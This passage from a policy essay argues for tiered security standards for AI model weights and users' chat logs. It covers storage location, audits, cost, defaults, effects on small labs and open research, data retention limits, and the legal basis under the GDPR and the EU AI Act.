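Anthropic calls preserving model weights low-cost. The drives cost little, but guarding them against a foreign intelligence service is expensive. Anthropic will also try to preserve the weights if the company ceases to exist, but Character.AI's bankruptcy raises the question of who would hold them then. The standard should bind any successor and forbid a transfer to anyone who can't meet the required level of security.

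### Location, review and cost

Storage within the EU, which is meant to let an independent authority check the data, would suit Europeans' chat logs. It would suit weights less well, because several leading developers are American and keep their main copies in the United States. If the EU, India and Brazil each demanded a local copy, thieves would have three more places to attack. It would be safer to require a register of every copy, as the EU Code already does, and to let a trusted authority inspect each site, though this would require governments to cooperate, and they may not.

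Independent review is the easiest part to apply to AI, because the need for it doesn't depend on what a company stores. The ePrivacy Directive, which the Court of Justice of the EU quoted in 2014, already requires that national authorities be able to audit telephone companies' security and recommend best practice. An AI authority would need the same powers and enough specialists to use them.

Cost is harder to account for. The standard could let a company choose the cheapest measures that would stop the attackers in question, but not a lower level of protection. This is fair for logs, since a company that can't afford level 3 can keep fewer conversations. But the protection required for weights may not exist. In 2024 RAND thought no developer could yet withstand the most capable states, so a strict rule would have stopped anyone from training a model that needed such protection.

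In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage discusses the view that protecting AI from such attackers is impossible, or would slow research too much to be worthwhile. Brundage calls this view reasonable, since an attacker needs to succeed only once, but still considers weights a good target for protection. If legislators agree but don't want to halt development, they could allow temporary exceptions. The authority, rather than the company, should grant these, publicly and for a fixed period.

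### Is it too vague to enforce?

"Lasting harm" is hardly more precise than "appropriate", and a company could spend years arguing that its logs belong at level 2. Default levels would prevent much of this arguing. The law could place any store of users' conversations at level 3, give every credential the same level as whatever it gives access to, and put freely available material at level 1. A company could apply for a lower level but would have to meet the default until the authority agreed.

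For nuclear rules, NTI advises making the main recommendations specific enough for regulators and reviewers to interpret consistently, and putting technical methods in separate guides that the IAEA can update faster. An AI statute could similarly set the security levels and specify the attackers to defend against, while an agency lists the measures. Much of that list already exists. Thiergart and colleagues cite the NIST catalogue and American standards for cloud services, shielded rooms and encryption hardware. An inspector can check whether a room or a chip meets such a standard.

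Defaults would not cover every new kind of asset, and two honest assessors would still sometimes disagree. These are weaknesses, but the present situation is worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers have made no public security commitments, so outsiders have nothing to enforce against them.

### Would it hurt small developers and open research?

Most small developers would have little to do. A university group that trains a model no better than those anyone can download would get a 1 for misuse. If its training data were also public, it would need only ordinary good practice. People who study published weights would have no duty to keep them secret.

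The standard would be costly for a small company that holds intimate data. For example, the maker of an app with 25 million users would have to pay for a yearly audit even if it had only ten employees. That seems right, because users suffer just as much when a small company leaks their conversations. The company could reduce the cost by deleting chats after a week or storing them only on users' phones.

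A harder case is a small laboratory that trains a model with a new and dangerous ability in virology. It would need level 4 protection and could never afford it, so the standard would in effect forbid the work. Governments could offer secure computing centres for such projects, though there would be few of them and established researchers might get priority.

A developer also has no duty to keep published weights secret, so the laboratory could avoid the whole expense of security by publishing its model, which might do as much damage as a theft. Nuclear law closes this loophole by controlling transfers as well as storage. A security standard for AI would need a similar rule on when developers may publish weights, and that rule would affect open research far more than requirements for locks and encryption.

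### Does good security excuse keeping too much?

The most serious objection is that companies would treat a certificate as permission to keep data. A provider that passes its level 3 audit could tell regulators that ten years of conversations are perfectly safe and that it may therefore keep them. Zuiderveen Borgesius and Arnbak's worry about proceduralisation applies here too. They feared that governments would use safeguards to justify mass surveillance. The largest AI companies could easily pay for level 3, so its cost would not push them to delete much.

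The law around the standard can remove this danger, though the standard itself can't. An authority should decide whether a company may keep the data before considering how well the company must protect them. The GDPR already limits storage to what the company's purposes require, and in 2014 the Court objected that nothing tied the length of retention to objective criteria (paragraph 64). Legislators could add maximum retention periods for ordinary conversations and state that passing a security audit is not evidence that keeping the data is lawful.

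Those additions matter because the Court has accepted security as part of the justification for retention. In the HADOPI case, it allowed general retention of IP addresses partly because companies would store them separately. A company's lawyers would make the same argument for retaining chat logs if the statute allowed it.

### What would the legal basis be?

The Court derived its security requirements from Article 8 of the Charter, which protects personal data, and paragraphs 54, 55 and 66 of the judgment all concern such data. They therefore offer no basis for protecting model weights that contain no personal data. Paragraph 42 mentions the right to "security" in Article 6, but the Court cited it to explain why fighting crime is a legitimate aim of a retention law. It didn't suggest that the right obliges private companies to guard dangerous things. A regulator who relied on Article 6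 to demand better protection for weights would probably lose.

The first half of the scale, harm to the people described, has a firmer basis. Data protection authorities could apply it now as guidance on Article 32 of the GDPR, much as the CNIL did for large databases. Guidance would not be enough if the state ordered the retention. An expert group had published security recommendations for the Data Retention Directive, but Zuiderveen Borgesius and Arnbak infer from the judgment that such voluntary standards can't satisfy the Charter, and that the law requiring retention must itself contain the security rules. The AI Act should therefore set the security levels for the logs it makes companies keep.

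For harm through misuse, the Commission could write the levels into its guidance on Article 55 of the AI Act to explain what counts as "adequate" cybersecurity. A model fine-tuned on patients' notes could fall under both laws. The data protection authority could then set *D* and the AI Office could set *M*, and the company would have to meet the higher of the two.

Some dangerous assets would still fall outside both laws. The 200 files of unpublished laboratory data on viruses describe no identifiable person and are not a model, so neither Article 32 nor Article 55 would directly oblige a developer to secure them. Protecting them under this standard would require a new law.
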